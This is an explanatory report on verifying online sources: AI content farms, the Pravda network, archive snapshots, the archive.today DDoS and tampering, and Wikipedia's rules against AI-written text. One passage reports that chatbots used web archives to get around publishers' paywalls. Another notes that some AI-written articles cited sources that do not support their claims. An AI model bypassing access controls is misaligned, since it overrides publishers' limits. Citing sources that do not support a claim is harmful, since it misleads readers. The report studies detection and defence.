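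Readers can judge a claim that many sites repeat by tracing it back to where it started. In February 2025 the network promoted a false story that Ukraine had secretly paid Ben Stiller, Angelina Jolie and other Hollywood actors. The story came with fabricated videos in the style of the entertainment channel E! News, and anyone who doubted the videos could find articles on a Pravda site that seemed to confirm them. Users on X debunked the story by pointing out that the videos did not appear on E! News's own platforms, so the number of other sites carrying it no longer mattered.

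Exposure and sanctions have not stopped the network. DFRLab's *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026) found it still republishing material in March 2026, after the EU sanctioned Tigerweb and its founder. Each language edition of Wikipedia decides for itself which sources are reliable, so a rating on one doesn't bind the others. In 2022, pro-Russian sites that English Wikipedia had blacklisted were still cited in the Russian, Arabic and Spanish editions.

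### Nearly 20,000 French news sites

Most AI-generated news sites exist to make money rather than to serve a government. The most thorough work on them comes from Next, a French technology news outlet. In early 2024 its journalist Jean-Marc Manach began receiving alerts from news sites he had never heard of, and found that their journalists didn't exist. By May he had identified about 75 of these sites. *IA et faux médias* (Truong, 2026), an article Next wrote with the charity Wikimédia France, puts the number of French-language sites at 1,000 in January 2025 and nearly 20,000 in November 2026. These figures include only the sites Next has found, so some of the increase comes from more searching. Next's free browser extension warns people when they visit a listed site and lets them report new ones. Next has received more than 5,000 reports.

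Jordaan (2026), in *He's found 15 000+ fake AI news sites*, reports that fewer than 300 publishers, mostly people working alone or tiny companies, launched more than three quarters of the sites. Many of the sites copy or paraphrase real journalism, and some publish invented stories, such as a report that banknotes would disappear in France from October 2025. They mainly try to appear in Google Discover, a feed of recommended articles on phones, because readers who click through see their advertisements. Others sell links that raise a customer's site in search results.

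GESTE's *Un quart des Français consultent des sites générés par l’IA* (2025), a press release from a French trade body for online publishers, reports that 251 AI-generated sites together reached 15.7 million people a month, about a quarter of the French population. More than three quarters of the visits came from Google. By April 2026, the audience of the 250 most visited AI-generated sites had grown to almost 40% of the population. GESTE includes sites that AI wrote only in part, whereas Next's extension flags sites that are mostly AI-generated, so the sites Next flags may have a smaller audience.

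Manach doesn't use AI-text detectors to classify a site, because he thinks they make too many mistakes in both directions. He looks for several clues that point the same way, and pays more attention to information about the site than to its prose:

- whether the named journalists exist, how many articles each of them publishes, and at what hours;
- whether the publisher in the site's legal notice is a real media company, and how many other sites it runs;
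- which other sites have the same owner in WHOIS, the public register of domain names, or use the same advertising ID;
- whether the articles rely heavily on the formatting, question-and-answer sections and tone typical of chatbots.

He has seen one supposed journalist publish 500 articles in a day, which is hard to explain innocently. The advertising ID is a particularly good clue because it is tied to how the operator gets paid, and moving every site to a separate advertising account is more trouble than asking a chatbot for a less mechanical style. Some operators have begun to create fake LinkedIn profiles for their invented journalists, so the first check will probably become less useful.

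Wikipedia volunteers have tested this method. In 2025 Next gave them a list of just over 800 AI-generated news sites that Wikipedia cited, to check whether each was an acceptable source. They found no false positives. If they checked all 800, the true error rate for sites like these is probably below 0.4%, which would still allow up to about 75 wrongly listed sites among 20,000, assuming Next has been equally careful with the sites it added later. The check couldn't show how many AI-generated sites Next had missed.

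The problem was much larger than it appeared from the first list. LaLIST's *Sites d'infos générés par IA* (2026) reports Next's announcement that Wikipedia had identified more than 30,000 references to 2,187 of the nearly 20,000 sites, or about 14 per cited site. Some of these references may not lead to synthetic text, because some of the sites employed journalists before replacing them with AI without telling readers. As with CNET, a reference from before the change may be good. No one has established how many of the sentences that rely on these references are wrong.

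Next and Wikimédia France announced a partnership on 12 November 2026 to remove these references and block future ones "à la racine" (at the root). The partnership includes a moderation tool aimed at AI-generated content farms. Volunteers planned to clean up 31 sites in the 31 days of December. At the average of 14 references per site, that would cover only about 430 of the 30,000 references, but they could cover far more by starting with the most cited sites.

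Judging sites is still much more efficient than checking footnotes one at a time. Software can find every link to a given site almost instantly, so one decision about a site applies, on average, to 14 references. An editor then has to decide what to do with each sentence that cites a rejected site. If the claim is true and well reported elsewhere, the editor needs to find a better source rather than delete the claim.

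### Counts in English and other languages

NewsGuard, an American company that rates news sites, has been counting AI-generated ones for longer. *The rise of AI-generated news websites*, from the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, reports that NewsGuard had found 49 in seven languages by April 2023. Jordaan reports that the count had reached 3,749 in 16 languages by July 2026.

The Decoder's *AI spam websites flood the web with false information* lists NewsGuard's three criteria. A significant share of the site's content must be AI-generated, the site must fail to disclose this, and its layout must make it look like ordinary human-written news. Unlike Next, NewsGuard starts with a detector, Pangram, which Wiki Education also uses. Human analysts then remove the false positives.

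NewsGuard's count was 3,749 sites across all 16 languages in the same month that Next's was 15,000 for French alone. Their criteria differ somewhat, but probably not enough to explain the gap, so NewsGuard's total is likely far too low. France may also have unusually many of these sites, because people there were selling video tutorials on gaming Google Discover as early as 2023. Manach had found about 1,500 sites in English by July 2026, but he has concentrated on French ones. The 133 Pravda links on English Wikipedia come from a single network, so they aren't an English equivalent of the 30,000 French references.

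### Slow lists and established names

Source lists are slow to cover new sites. Next's count of French sites rose by about 19,000 in 22 months, or more than 850 a month. If each site needed two significant discussions to go on the perennial sources list, editors would have to hold over 1,700 a month for these sites alone. Axios' *Fraudsters create 200+ AI slop websites in one operation* (2026) describes one advertising scheme that used prompt templates to produce more than 200 sites. Some sites also need to exist only briefly to serve their purpose. Huo (2026), in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*, reported days before the US midterm elections that ChatGPT was drawing on sites of unknown origin that posed as local newspapers in key House races. This would be a problem even if the sites were written without AI, and a rating after election day would have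 come too late.

A source isn't approved just because it is missing from Wikipedia's perennial sources list. The list only records past disputes, so an editor can challenge an unknown site on the day it appears, and the contributor then has to defend it. But this depends on somebody noticing the site, and tens of thousands of references got past Wikipedia's volunteers.

Judging operators rather than individual sites would help. If fewer than 300 publishers are behind most of the French sites, editors could make a few hundred decisions instead of 20,000, and shared ownership records or advertising IDs would often connect a new site to an operator they already knew. However, Waugh reports that operators often move to new addresses when exposed, and that Manach keeps his full list secret for this reason. Wikipedia's ratings depend on public argument, and a publisher on a secret list can't easily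 contest a mistake. The list of 800 was a reasonable compromise, since it gave volunteers the sites that Wikipedia already cited and let them check the judgments.

Lists also favour established outlets, and this criticism is harder to answer. A careful new local paper can look much like a content farm, since both may have an unfamiliar name, a tiny staff and no coverage elsewhere. An established name does not guarantee reliability either. Manach found that on some websites belonging to one of France's three main internet media groups, half of the journalists did not exist.

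Wikipedia editors can correct unfair ratings, at least when someone complains. In 2019 they deprecated the television channel 112 Ukraine in a batch of sources associated with Russian disinformation. According to Wikipedia's perennial sources list, someone later pointed out that nobody had discussed the channel individually. Editors debated it again in 2020 and reached a rough consensus that it was generally unreliable.

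Relying on reputation is partly a sensible response to sources being easy to fabricate. Employers on Freelancer.com also relied on reputation when cover letters became less informative. Wrongly rejecting a good source usually does an encyclopedia less harm than accepting a fake one, because editors can often find the same fact elsewhere, while a false claim with a footnote may spread to other sites. But when only one small outlet covers a place or subject, editors who reject it may have no other source for the fact.

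## Archive links: keeping the cited copy

Even a source that editors have accepted may not stay online. Salon, an American online magazine that Wikipedia's editors rate as marginally reliable, announced on 5 November 2026 that it was closing after 31 years. According to *Salon's closure and its 250,000 articles in the Wayback Machine* (2026), more than 250,000 of its articles are in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages that the non-profit Internet Archive has been building since 1996. At the end of November it was unclear how long the originals would remain on Salon's site. If they disappear, anyone checking a footnote to Salon will need a copy that the archive made beforehand.

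### How citations decay

A link can stop leading to the cited content because of *link rot* or *content drift*. Link rot happens when the address stops working because the owner closes the site, stops paying for the domain name or moves every article to a new address. In content drift, the address still works but the content has changed.

Link rot is common. A 2024 Pew Research Center study, cited by the Internet Archive, found that 38% of web pages from 2013 were inaccessible a decade later. About a quarter of all the pages Pew sampled from across the decade had disappeared. *Archiving URLs*, a guide to preserving links, describes an older study which found that about 13% of the web links in prestigious journals were dead after two years.

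Drift is harder to measure than dead links, because somebody has to compare the current page with an older copy and decide whether the change matters. A count of dead links doesn't include pages that have drifted, so the share of old citations that no longer lead to the cited text must be higher than the share of dead links.

Drift can also mislead the people who check citations. When a cited page has changed and no longer contains the claim, an editor sees what looks like failed verification, whereas a dead link shows that something is missing. Without an older copy, the editor can't tell whether the page has changed or the contributor never read it.

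### How a snapshot gets into a footnote

An *archive snapshot* is a dated copy of a web page that a third party keeps. Most snapshots come from *crawlers*, programs that visit pages automatically. A crawler requests an address, much as a browser would, and the archive stores whatever the server sends back, with the address and the time. Anyone can also ask the Wayback Machine to copy a particular page with its Save Page Now form. Wikipedia's *Help:Archiving a source* lists other services, including Perma.cc, Ghostarchive and the Japanese site Megalodon.

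A Wikipedia footnote can hold the original address, the address of a snapshot and the snapshot's date. Many of these archive links come from InternetArchiveBot, software that looks for dead links in articles, searches the Wayback Machine for a copy from around the time the editor consulted the page, and adds it to the footnote.

The bot doesn't check whether the page supports the sentence. In item A, a chatbot's sentence cites a real source that doesn't contain the claim, so an archive link would only preserve the mismatch. That would still help the next editor, who can be sure the claim was missing from the start. But if the only snapshot was taken after the page changed, it preserves the wrong version.

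Often there is no snapshot. Sawood Alam, a data scientist at the Internet Archive, found that the Wayback Machine had preserved roughly 15% of the pages that had otherwise vanished. If that rate applies to Pew's whole sample, about 25 of every 100 pages have disappeared, and the archive has copies of about 4 of those. Pages that Wikipedia cites are probably archived more often, since editors and bots save them on purpose.

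Fact-checkers usually archive a post before they write about it, because whoever posted it may delete or edit it once it attracts attention. Readers would then have only the fact-checker's word for what the post contained. Researchers at the University of Amsterdam examined 1,991 European fact-checks about the war in Ukraine and found that about one in seven of their links led to an archived page. The fact-checkers mostly used archives for material that tends to disappear or that platforms restrict, such as Facebook posts.

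### What a snapshot proves

A snapshot is evidence only of what a particular address served to a particular archive at a particular time. The server may have sent something different to subscribers or to readers in another country. A snapshot of a paywalled article may contain only the first two paragraphs. Archives also store a page's text and pictures as separate files, and sometimes combine files from different dates when they display the page, so a picture may be newer than the text around it.

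If somebody archives the anonymous fake picture in item C, the snapshot shows only that the picture was online by the date of the snapshot. A snapshot doesn't show that the content was true or that a person made it.

Sometimes the date is all a fact-checker needs. A 2025 snapshot of the AI-generated reel behind the roller-coaster picture would prove that the picture couldn't show an accident in October 2026, and nobody would have to judge whether it looked artificial. The same reasoning works for item B, the genuine photograph with a false caption, if the photograph was online before the event in the caption.

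### Snapshots from before generative AI

A snapshot's date can also help establish whether a person or an AI wrote the text, because hardly any web pages contained language-model text before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. A snapshot from 2019 almost certainly contains human writing, and unlike an AI-text detector's verdict, this conclusion doesn't depend on style. But the date only rules out recent generators, and people were already writing spam and doctoring photographs in 2019.

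A content farm can generate a story today and date it March 2018, but it can't easily get a 2018 capture of it into the Wayback Machine. An early capture is much stronger evidence for the printed date than a missing capture is against it, because crawlers miss many genuine pages.

Old snapshots are particularly useful for citing publishers that replaced their journalists with AI, as some of the French sites on Next's list did, because an editor can link to a copy from before the change. Dated copies can also help editors detect circular sourcing. If a sentence was in Wikipedia in 2023 and the news article that now supports it first appeared in 2025, the journalist may well have copied it from Wikipedia.

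All of this assumes that the archive recorded the date and content correctly and has left them alone since.

### The archive.today case

In February 2026 Wikipedia's editors discovered that archive.today, also known as archive.is, had altered saved pages. An anonymous operator launched the archive in 2012. It saves pages on request, ignores site owners' instructions to crawlers and often captures articles behind paywalls. It was popular with fact-checkers, accounting for 44% of archived links in the University of Amsterdam study, compared with 29% for the Wayback Machine. English Wikipedia had about 695,000 links to it on some 400,000 pages.

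The trouble began with a 2023 post in which the Finnish blogger Jani Patokallio tried to work out who ran and funded the site. In early January 2026, somebody using the name "Nora" complained to the blog's hosting company that the post was defamatory. The company heard Patokallio's reply and left the post up.

archive.today then began using its visitors for a *distributed denial-of-service attack*, which floods a website with requests from many computers at once to make it unreachable. Patokallio dates the start to around 11 January, in a statement quoted in Pixel Envy's *Wikipedia Deprecates Archive.today After Its Owner Seemingly Launched a Targeted DDoS Campaign*. The operator hid a script in the page that asks visitors to prove they are human, so someone who had clicked on a Wikipedia footnote could take part without knowing it. According to heise online's *Archive.today*, the script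 made each visitor's browser send a request to Patokallio's blog every 300 milliseconds. That is 200 requests a minute from one open page, so a thousand people with the page open would send over 3,000 a second.

Mitchsavl's *English Wikipedia deprecates archive.today after DDoS against blog, altered content*, an article in the newspaper that Wikipedia's editors write, reports that an editor mentioned the script on a technical forum on 5 February and that a formal request for comment began on 7 February. According to Ars Technica (2026), editors could remove or hide every link and blacklist the site, discourage new links while keeping the old ones, or do nothing.

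Editors who wanted to keep the links argued mainly that many sources survived nowhere else. Opponents didn't want to send readers to a page that misused their computers. They also had an old grievance against the site, which the community had blacklisted in 2013, partly because an unapproved bot was adding links to it, and had unblocked in 2016. As a compromise, several editors proposed that Wikipedia make its own copies of the snapshots with the scripts removed. The Wikimedia Foundation urged editors to weigh the decision carefully but, according to heise online's *Hundreds of thousands of links*, was prepared to intervene if they couldn't agree.

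On 18 February editors found that the operator had altered some of the snapshots. Tom's Hardware's *Wikipedia officially blacklists all links to Archive Today over bizarre DDOS attack* reports that in the archived copy of somebody else's blog post, the name "Nora" had become "Jani Patokallio", so that Patokallio appeared to have written comments there. Mitchsavl describes "Nora" as one of the operator's aliases. On 20 February the discussion, which involved more than 200 editors, ended with a consensus to deprecate archive.today, remove the links and eventually blacklist it.

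In the comments under Mitchsavl's article, one editor reasonably objected that the known tampering involved a single, unusual dispute. The site had about 500 million snapshots by 2021, and the overwhelming majority are probably accurate, but a reader who follows a footnote can't tell which ones. The operator later reversed the changes, so an altered snapshot can look normal a week later. Editors could still show what had happened because they had saved the altered pages in other archives.

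Editors have to decide what to do with each of the 695,000 links. If the original page is still online, an editor can delete the archive link. If it isn't, the editor can look for a copy at the Internet Archive or Ghostarchive, or cite a source that doesn't need an archive, such as a printed newspaper. Tom's Hardware gives an estimate that 15% of the links, or about 104,000, are irreplaceable. The sentences that depend on them may be true and may have had excellent sources, but readers can no longer check them through a link that Wikipedia accepts.

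The decision applied only to English Wikipedia. The French edition followed it, but an administrator declined a request to blacklist the site on all Wikimedia projects because too many of them used it and one community's consensus wasn't enough.

### News publishers and the Wayback Machine

The Wayback Machine is the obvious replacement for archive.today, but news publishers have been withdrawing from it. They worry that AI companies will take their articles from the archive to train models without paying.

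Publishers can restrict the Internet Archive in several ways. The mildest is a line in *robots.txt*, a file that asks unwanted crawlers to stay away, but they can ignore it. heise online's *Fighting AI training* notes that the Internet Archive announced in 2017 that it would no longer always obey such requests, but it seems to be obeying those from publishers such as Le Monde and El País. The New York Times goes further and blocks the archive's crawlers outright. According to Techdirt's *News Publishers Are Now Blocking The Internet Archive*, the Guardian has had its article pages filtered out of the Wayback Machine's public search by address, though its homepages and topic pages remain. A search for the Des Moines Register produces a message that the site is excluded. Such an exclusion can prevent new snapshots and also hide old ones, including some from before generative AI.

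In January 2026 the journalism publication Nieman Lab checked the robots.txt files of 1,167 news sites and found that 241, in nine countries, disallowed at least one of four crawlers it associated with the Internet Archive. Most of the 241 belonged to one company, USA Today Co., so there were far fewer than 241 separate decisions.

Another figure, 23, comes from a different count. WIRED's *The Internet's Most Powerful Archiving Tool Is in Peril* (2026) reported in April that 23 major news sites were blocking a crawler called ia_archiverbot, according to the AI-detection startup Originality AI. All 241 sites in the other count were news sites, but Lozo (2026), in *News outlets like NYT and USA Today are blocking the Internet Archive*, then described 23 news organisations as "among the 241 sites", which suggests that the other 218 were not. Mark Graham, the director of the Wayback Machine,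 has said that the Wayback Machine doesn't use ia_archiverbot, so although the 23 sites had shown that they wanted to keep the archive out, they may not have succeeded.

Deck and Tameez (2026) report in *More than 340 local news outlets are limiting the Internet Archive’s access* that by May the total had risen to 382 sites in ten countries, 342 of them local. Part of this increase of more than 50% may come from a wider search, because Nieman Lab had added crawlers to its list and looked at sites outside the original database. The list also includes one crawler that Graham says the Wayback Machine doesn't use. Deck and Tameez kept it because publishers were blocking it in the belief that the Wayback Machine did use it. The count is therefore a better measure of publishers' intentions than of missing pages.

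No publisher has confirmed to Nieman Lab that an AI company took its articles from the Wayback Machine. The Internet Archive calls fears of such scraping unfounded and says it limits bulk access and watches for scraping. "Unfounded" is probably too strong, because the journalist Henk van Ess found in 2025 that several chatbots used web archives to get around paywalls while answering questions. In one case, ChatGPT retrieved an entire Economist article through archive.today. Retrieving an article to answer a question is different from collecting training data, but a publisher that sells subscriptions has reason to dislike both.

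Wikipedia's sourcing rules direct editors towards established newspapers, but publishers' blocks on archiving now make these papers' online articles among the hardest to preserve. Mike Masnick, who runs Techdirt, points out that future historians will be able to consult archived content farms but not The New York Times. Preserving local papers matters even more, because they often shut down and are often the only source on a subject. The blocks also make archives like archive.today more attractive, because an operator who ignores publishers' wishes can offer pages that the Wayback Machine can't.

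Lozo reported in April that Graham was in talks with publishers to regain access. Slashdot's *340 Local News Outlets Now Blocking the Internet Archive* describes a programme, run by the Internet Archive and two journalism organisations, that aims to train 300 newsrooms in digital preservation by the end of 2027. A newsroom that keeps its own archive protects its work against a server failure or a careless redesign, but it can't give readers independent evidence of what it originally published. Readers need that evidence most when a newspaper has quietly changed a story. A commenter on Techdirt suggests that publishers could give the Internet Archive a private feed under embargo. This would save the articles for later researchers without opening them to AI companies now, but editors checking a footnote this year still couldn't read the archived copies.

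### Making archives easier to check

An ordinary web page has no signature that would let someone confirm years later who published it, so anyone who relies on a snapshot must trust a third party to have copied the page correctly, to leave the copy unaltered and to keep operating. archive.today has altered copies it held. WebCite, an archive for scholarly citations, was offline from October 2021 to June 2023 and no longer accepts new pages.

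The simplest remedy is to save each page in several archives. If three archives each had an independent 10% chance of losing or altering a page, the chance that all three would fail would be 0.1%. Real failures are less independent, because a publisher that blocks one archive will probably block the others. The archives must also capture the page separately. Users can copy snapshots from archive.today into the Wayback Machine, and if the first copy is false, the second will match it, which is another case of circular sourcing. Two accurate captures may also differ slightly because the site updated a headline or served a different advertisement between them, so a person has to check the differences.

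Saving extra copies can be automated, so it doesn't need volunteers. Taking three snapshots for each citation edit made with the visual editor on English Wikipedia would have required about 235,000 captures in December 2025. The Wayback Machine already holds more than a trillion.

A second remedy is to publish a *hash* of each snapshot. A hash is a short code that software computes from a file. With a common method called SHA-256 it is 64 characters long, and changing a single letter of the file produces a completely different code. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same code. The procedure would be:

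1. The archive captures a page and saves it as a file.
2. Software computes the file's hash and stores it somewhere that the archive's operator can't edit, such as the Wikipedia footnote itself.
3. Years later, a reader downloads the file, computes the hash again and compares the two.

If the operator has replaced "Nora" with "Jani Patokallio" in the meantime, the codes won't match. C2PA uses hashes in a similar way to reveal changes to media files. But the reader needs access to the stored file, so a hash is no help once the file is gone, and archive.today has not offered downloads of pages saved since November 2019. A mismatch also doesn't show what changed or why, and an archive may have a good reason to edit a copy, such as removing someone's home address.

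A hash in a footnote doesn't prove when the file existed, because somebody could have added the hash or changed the footnote later. To establish a date, the archive can send the hash to an independent *trusted timestamp* service, which adds the current time and signs the two together. Anyone with the service's public key can then confirm that the file existed no later than that time. Even a large archive needs few signatures, because software can combine hashes in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on until one hash remains. One signature on that hash can cover a million snapshots, and a reader needs only about 20 intermediate hashes to confirm that a particular snapshot was among them.

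A timestamp doesn't show that the file came from the website, since someone who invents a newspaper page today can have it timestamped today. Timestamps therefore work best together with separate captures, because a forger would have to deceive or recruit several archives at the same moment.

No one can honestly backdate a timestamp. If an archive stamps a 2015 snapshot in December 2026, the stamp proves only that the file existed in December 2026, so readers still have to trust the archive about the eleven years before that. But stamping old snapshots now would prevent anyone from later fabricating more "old" pages and mixing them in with the real ones.

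## Rules on who may write: bans and disclosure

The rules described so far apply to a claim and its source, regardless of who wrote the sentence. Since late 2022, many communities have added rules about AI authorship. Some ban AI text, and others have a *disclosure rule*, which lets contributors use AI as long as they say so.

Items A and D both came from a chatbot. A rule that sources must support the claims they are cited for removes A, whose source doesn't contain the claim, and keeps D, which a person has checked. A ban on AI text removes both, but doesn't cover a sentence that a person wrote without reading the source.

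### Why Wikipedia added a rule it didn't strictly need

For three years after ChatGPT appeared, English Wikipedia had no general AI policy. *WikiProject AI Cleanup/Policies*, a page by the volunteers who find and repair AI text, explains that existing content policies already covered many of the problems that led other platforms to write AI policies. In November 2025 the site had only scattered rules. For example, editors couldn't use wholly AI-generated images or cite AI-generated text as a source, and they could hide talk-page comments that a chatbot had obviously written.

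In March 2026 editors nevertheless adopted a near-total ban on AI-written article text. Wikipedia's information page on large language models calls the ban "somewhat intentionally redundant", because editors could already remove bad AI text under the older policies. But the ban changes who has to check the text. The verifiability policy requires anyone who objects to a sourced statement to name a specific problem. Under the ban, editors who are certain or nearly certain that a language model wrote the text can act without finding a particular false sentence, and anyone who wants to keep the text has to show that it complies.

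This is a kind of profiling, and it is reasonable only if AI text fails often enough. In Wiki Education's review, more than two thirds of the flagged articles failed verification, which suggests that text from the chatbots of 2022 to 2025 did. If the staff had deleted all 178 articles unread, they would have lost at most 59 acceptable ones and saved about half the staff a month of work. As chatbots improve, more of the deleted articles will be sound, which weakens the case for deleting them unread. A ban may still be justified, though, because spot checks will also miss more of the faulty articles.

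Speed was another reason for the ban. Adair (2026), in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*, reports that in early March a suspected bot called TomWikiAssist wrote several articles and edited others. Ellia Lebleu, who proposed the ban, pointed out that an AI agent can work 24 hours a day and cause far more disruption than a person, even a person with a chatbot. The older rules rested on the assumption that adding an article took some effort. The information page describes an informal social contract in which editors put in enough work that others needn't clean up after them. A contributor who pastes in a chatbot's article breaks that contract even if the article is accurate.

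### Speedy deletion under G15

The first major AI rule on English Wikipedia was narrower than the ban. Editors normally discuss a proposed deletion for about a week. *Speedy deletion* allows an administrator to skip the discussion when a page meets one of a fixed list of criteria, and in August 2025 editors added criterion G15, for pages that a language model generated and no human reasonably reviewed. It has three triggers:

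- **Leftover chatbot replies.** 404 Media gives the examples "Here is your Wikipedia article on" and "Up to my last training update".
- **Abnormal technical markers**, such as the internal codes that some chatbots use to refer to their search results.
- **Nonexistent or implausible citations**, such as a paper on beetles in an article about computer science.

An administrator has to rule out innocent explanations for a bad citation, such as a typing error or a dead link. A single faulty citation isn't enough to decide the matter, according to *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the clean-up. An archive snapshot, such as one in the Wayback Machine, helps by showing that a missing source once existed.

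All three triggers are evidence that nobody read the page before posting it. A contributor who had read the draft would have deleted "Here is your Wikipedia article on". G15 is therefore partly a rule against posting unreviewed text, and a carefully checked AI draft wouldn't normally qualify for deletion under it.

A detector score can't show whether anyone reviewed the page, and 林 reports that even a very high score isn't a valid basis for speedy deletion. The person who wrote the page also has no way to contest a score from a commercial classifier, whereas anyone can verify a leftover chatbot phrase. Wikipedia's advice page on signs of AI writing explains that G15 uses only the "most objective and least contestable" indications. An article full of words like "vibrant" and "pivotal" may well come from a chatbot, but chatbots learned those words from people. *How Wikipedia is fighting AI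 slop content* notes that stylistic signs may not be the sole basis for deletion either.

The creator of a page can press a button to contest its deletion and explain why on the talk page. If an administrator has already deleted the page, the creator can request a formal review or ask that administrator to reconsider.

G15 mostly catches careless people. According to the information page, its criteria are fairly technical and "seldom apply", so most AI articles go through the ordinary deletion process or back to draft. The advice page also includes a warning against treating the surface signs as the problem, since removing them may only make the text harder to detect. WikiProject AI Cleanup dealt with an article on the beetle *Estola albosignata* in which an AI-written passage cited real German and French publications. Both were off-topic, and the French one was about a different creature.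 Correcting only the style would have left the mistake in place and made it harder to notice.

Members of the project, which volunteers founded in 2023, therefore start with a sentence whose style seems suspicious, open the cited source, and then look at what else the same contributor has added recently. They can use a tool called WikiBlame to find who inserted a particular passage. The project's guide recommends talking to the contributor first, and asking rather than accusing if there is any doubt. Cases too large for one volunteer go to a public noticeboard.

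### The ban of March 2026

Before the ban, the guideline on AI writing covered only new articles. Willison (2025) quotes the version that editors adopted on 24 November 2025, which advised against using language models to generate articles "from scratch". Someone could still paste a chatbot's paragraphs into an existing article without breaking the guideline. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* reports that administrators received more and more complaints about AI until editors were overwhelmed, and that editors accepted a replacement on 20 March 2026. The vote was 44 to 2, although Quartz gives it as 40 to 2.

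Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models now prohibits using a language model to generate or rewrite article content. It has two exceptions:

1. Editors may use a model to copyedit their own writing, if they review the suggestions and the model adds no content of its own.
2. Editors may use a model to translate an article from another language's Wikipedia, under separate guidance. Quartz adds that they must know the original language well enough to check the result.

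The first exception originally allowed "refinements", which might have included rewriting a whole paragraph. The version reproduced in Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) allows only "basic copyedits". According to the information page, this means fixing spelling, punctuation and simple formatting, and occasionally removing a redundant word or splitting a long sentence. Any real rephrasing counts as rewriting. This limit follows from the sourcing rules, because a footnote supports a particular wording. If a chatbot shortens a sentence by changing "may cause" to "causes", it creates a failed verification.

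The ban still lets editors ask a chatbot for an outline, for ideas, or for places where a long article repeats itself or contradicts its summary box. It also applies to drafts, so a contributor can't save raw chatbot text as a draft and correct it later. Editors need more than stylistic evidence to punish someone. Under the guideline, they should consider whether the text complies with the content policies and what else the person has been editing.

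Adair found that editors were pleased that the rule was simple. One of them, Barkeep49, also hoped that readers would come to see the advantages of an encyclopedia written by humans. This is a reason to care whether a person or an AI wrote a text, even when the text is accurate. David Lovett, who writes about Wikipedia, liked the spirit of the guideline but thought it wasn't strict enough.

#### Removing text without reading it

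Editors have since extended the same reasoning to people who added large amounts of AI text. If someone contributed 300 passages over a year and other editors have established that many came from a chatbot, checking the rest individually could take weeks. Wikipedia's guideline on presumptive removal of AI-generated content lets editors undo the whole series without reviewing each passage if the contributor is blocked or has largely stopped editing, and the passages match the known AI edits in timing and pattern. If that person is an article's only significant author, an editor can tag the article for deletion. If nobody removes the tag within five days, an uninvolved administrator checks that the conditions apply and deletes the article.

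Anyone can reverse a presumptive removal by taking responsibility for the text, which means checking every source and reworking whatever doesn't comply. Someone could therefore restore Item D, but they would have to repeat the check that its first author made. That wastes some effort, but much less than if volunteers had to verify everything a prolific chatbot user had added before removing any of it.

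#### A warning at the moment of pasting

The Wikimedia Foundation also tries to warn contributors before they publish text copied from chatbots. A feature called LLM Paste Check has been on by default in English Wikipedia's visual editor since 24 September 2026. Text copied from a chatbot's page can carry hidden information about its source. If someone pastes a long enough passage carrying such information from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot or DeepSeek, the software shows a warning and offers to remove the text. Contributors can keep it, but the software then asks them why.

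The check relies on an attached record, not on style, so people shouldn't be flagged merely for writing like a chatbot. It is also trivial to avoid, since retyping the text or passing it through a plain-text program would remove the hidden information. It will mainly affect newcomers who don't know about the ban, who are also the people most likely to change their minds.

### Is there less AI text on Wikipedia?

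Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff made an early estimate of how much new Wikipedia content is AI-generated in *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*. They ran two detectors on recently created pages, setting the thresholds to wrongly flag only 1% of pages from before GPT-3.5. The detectors flagged over 5% of new English articles from August 2024. Brooks and colleagues regarded such figures as lower bounds.

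Later estimates were considerably higher. According to an interview with Lebleu published in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum on 21 October 2026, AI generated about 20% of new articles and drafts in late 2025 and 15 to 16% in early 2026. These figures include drafts, so they aren't directly comparable with the 5%.

The fall could mean that fewer people were adding chatbot text because they had learned that editors would delete it. It could also mean that people were adding as much as before, but less of it was recognisable. Newer models produce fewer obvious patterns, and anyone who wants to avoid the telltale signs can look them up in public lists.

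The second explanation is that detection got worse while behaviour stayed the same. If the true share was 21% throughout, a method that caught 95% of AI text in late 2025 and 75% a few months later would produce almost exactly these numbers. Accuracy would have had to drop steeply in a short time, so at least part of the fall is probably real. The March ban can't explain much of it, because most of early 2026 had passed before editors adopted it, but G15 and the narrower guideline were already in force.

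Researchers could test which explanation is right by running new articles from the latest chatbots through the same detection method. If the method still caught as many as before, the fall would be real. They could also check the citations in a random sample of articles that no detector had flagged. An increase in articles where nearly every citation failed would suggest that AI text was escaping detection.

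### Rules on Reddit and Stack Overflow

Reddit leaves most decisions about AI to the volunteer moderators of its forums, called subreddits, who write their own rules. In *AI Rules?*, Lloyd, Gosciak and colleagues (2024) collected information on more than 300,000 public subreddits and used a language model, tested against human judgments, to find rules that mention AI. In November 2024, about 4% of English-language subreddits with published rules had at least one about AI (4,251 of 99,969).

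Among 227,737 subreddits that appeared in both the July 2023 and November 2024 collections, the share with AI rules more than doubled, but only to 1.2%. These rules were much more common in big communities. Of the largest 1% of subreddits in the 2024 sample, 17% had one, so an ordinary Reddit user was more likely to encounter an AI rule than the 1.2% suggests. The study couldn't count moderators who removed AI posts under an older rule against spam or low-quality answers.

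Lloyd and colleagues sorted the rules by strictness into outright bans, bans with exceptions and disclosure requirements, and recorded the reasons given for them. Rules about images were more common than rules about text, and the usual concerns were quality and authenticity. Subreddits about art and celebrities were especially likely to have AI rules, while those for social support were less likely to. Much of this has little to do with misinformation. Members of a drawing forum, for example, may want to see what people have drawn, and a generated picture disappoints them even if it misleads nobody.

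Lloyd, Joseph Reagle and Mor Naaman interviewed Reddit moderators about AI content for *There Has To Be a Lot That We're Missing* (2023). The moderators' concerns included lower quality on r/food, less accurate information on r/AskHistorians and strained relationships between members on r/politics. They didn't share one definition of AI-generated content. Some communities banned generated images but allowed text, or objected mainly to automated accounts. The moderators also found their rules hard to enforce because they had no reliable test and relied on slow, fallible rules of thumb.

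r/AskHistorians, where members answer questions about the past, can rely partly on its sourcing practice. It expects thorough answers from people who know the subject. They needn't list sources at the outset but must provide them if another member asks. A chatbot can also produce a reading list on request, but a follow-up question about what one of the books argues is harder to bluff through in front of historians who have read it. This depends on having such historians around, and few forums do.

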